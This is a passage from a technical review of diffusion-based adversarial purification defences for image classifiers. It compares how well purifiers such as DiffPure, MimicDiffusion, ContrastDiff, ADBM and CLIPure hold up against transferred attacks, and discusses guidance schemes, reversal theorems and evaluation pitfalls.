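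The attack's success depended heavily on which purifier was used to build it. When Wang and colleagues built it with the mean filter instead of DDIM, it succeeded 100% of the time against the Gaussian filter but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, so a perturbation that survives blurring may not survive diffusion. The diffusion purifiers seem to leave similar perturbations in place, perhaps because they have learned similar manifolds and all preserve changes along them. This explanation is untested because Wang and colleagues didn't measure the tangent and normal parts of their perturbations.

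The attacker in this experiment knew neither the purifier nor the random draws, and still succeeded in most cases against an ordinary classifier. Keeping the draws secret gave much less protection here than it gave Liu and Wei's purifier on CIFAR-10, but the experiments used different images, classifiers and attacks, so it is hard to say why.

Tests of newer defences don't always use the strongest available attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purifier, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models and that PGD with averaged draws tests them better. It still uses AutoAttack, with exact gradients through the whole purifier, so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training. Exact gradients remove one known weakness of such tests, but the resulting robust accuracy is still best read as an upper bound until someone repeats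 the test with PGD and fixed draws.

### Guiding the purifier

A purifier that may wander to a different natural image needs some way to keep the right content. Many methods therefore guide the denoising. Classifier guidance follows from Bayes' rule, by which the score of images that belong to class y is

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

The diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier supplies the second, so each denoising step can move towards images that are both natural and typical of class y.

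The user of a generator chooses the label y, but a defender doesn't know the correct label for an attacked image. Using the classifier's label for that image would steer the purifier towards the attacker's class, much as the anti-adversary method strengthens whatever the classifier already predicts. Guiding the purifier with the attacked image itself can preserve the perturbation along with the content. Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP, described earlier, showed large losses of robustness from this kind of guidance, though Liu and colleagues measured much smaller ones.

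Two of the purifiers in Wang and colleagues' test use more elaborate guidance. MimicDiffusion is designed to imitate how the diffusion model would process the clean image, and ContrastDiff uses contrastive guidance, which draws on comparisons between images. The transferred attack succeeded on 80.8% of images against MimicDiffusion and 58.0% against ContrastDiff, compared with 63.6% against DiffPure. Guidance therefore brought no consistent benefit in this test. The purifiers also differ in their number of steps and other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance.

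A guided purifier needs an extra check if its guidance uses the attacked image or its predicted label, because the attack can then change the guidance as well as the starting point of denoising. The experimenter should run the purifier once with guidance from the attacked image and once with guidance from the clean one, keeping the input and random draws the same. The distance between the two outputs measures how much the attack changes the result through the guidance.

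### Training the purifier to return to the original

An ordinary diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise added to clean images, and the defence relies on this ability carrying over to adversarial perturbations. *ADBM* (2024) instead trains the model to recover the clean original from an attacked image with added noise. The name, short for adversarial diffusion bridge model, refers to this bridge between the attacked image and the clean one. Liu and colleagues also train on adversarial perturbations, with a similar aim.

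*ADBM* supports the design with two theorems about reversal. The first is that if the purifier denoises in a single deterministic step and the training loss is at most L, the expected distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most a constant times L, so a loss of zero would mean perfect removal. The second is that, with infinitely many denoising steps, the bridge is more likely than DiffPure to return an attacked image to the clean one.

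These theorems concern individual images and their own originals, so they address the gap in the distribution theorem. But the loss can't reach zero once noise has hidden some of the detail, because several clean images could have produced the same noisy one. A single step can do no better than return their average. If a detail varies across natural images with standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smallest possible mean squared error is s²σ²/(s² + σ²). When s equals σ, this error is half the detail's original variance.

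The loss is also an average over the perturbations used in training. An attacker who targets the finished purifier looks for the perturbations it handles worst, and a low average is weak evidence of how it does on those. Gong and colleagues' denoiser had the same problem, since it did much worse when the attack took it into account. Wang and colleagues list *ADBM* among the diffusion purifiers but didn't include it in their transfer test.

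*CLIPure* (2025) measures reversal differently. It purifies an image's CLIP features instead of its pixels, which avoids the objection about pixel distance. It treats the attack and the purification as two random processes and calculates the KL divergence between the pair (attacked, purified) and the pair (clean, attacked), taking time order into account. Because each pair links an input to its output, this measure can detect some mismatches that the distribution theorem misses. In the earlier example of clusters at 1 and −1, a purifier that leaves each attacked point where it is would score badly, although the overall distributions are identical.

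However, the calculation treats the attack as a random process with Gaussian steps, whereas a real attacker chooses each step to cause an error. A direct measurement avoids this assumption. For a bridge or a feature-space purifier, the experimenter can compute attacks through the finished system, fix the random draws, and measure the distance from the clean original to the anchor point and the compression of those attacks. A bridge that works as intended should make both small. By contrast, DiffPure's anchor points lie more than three times as far from the originals as the attacked images do.
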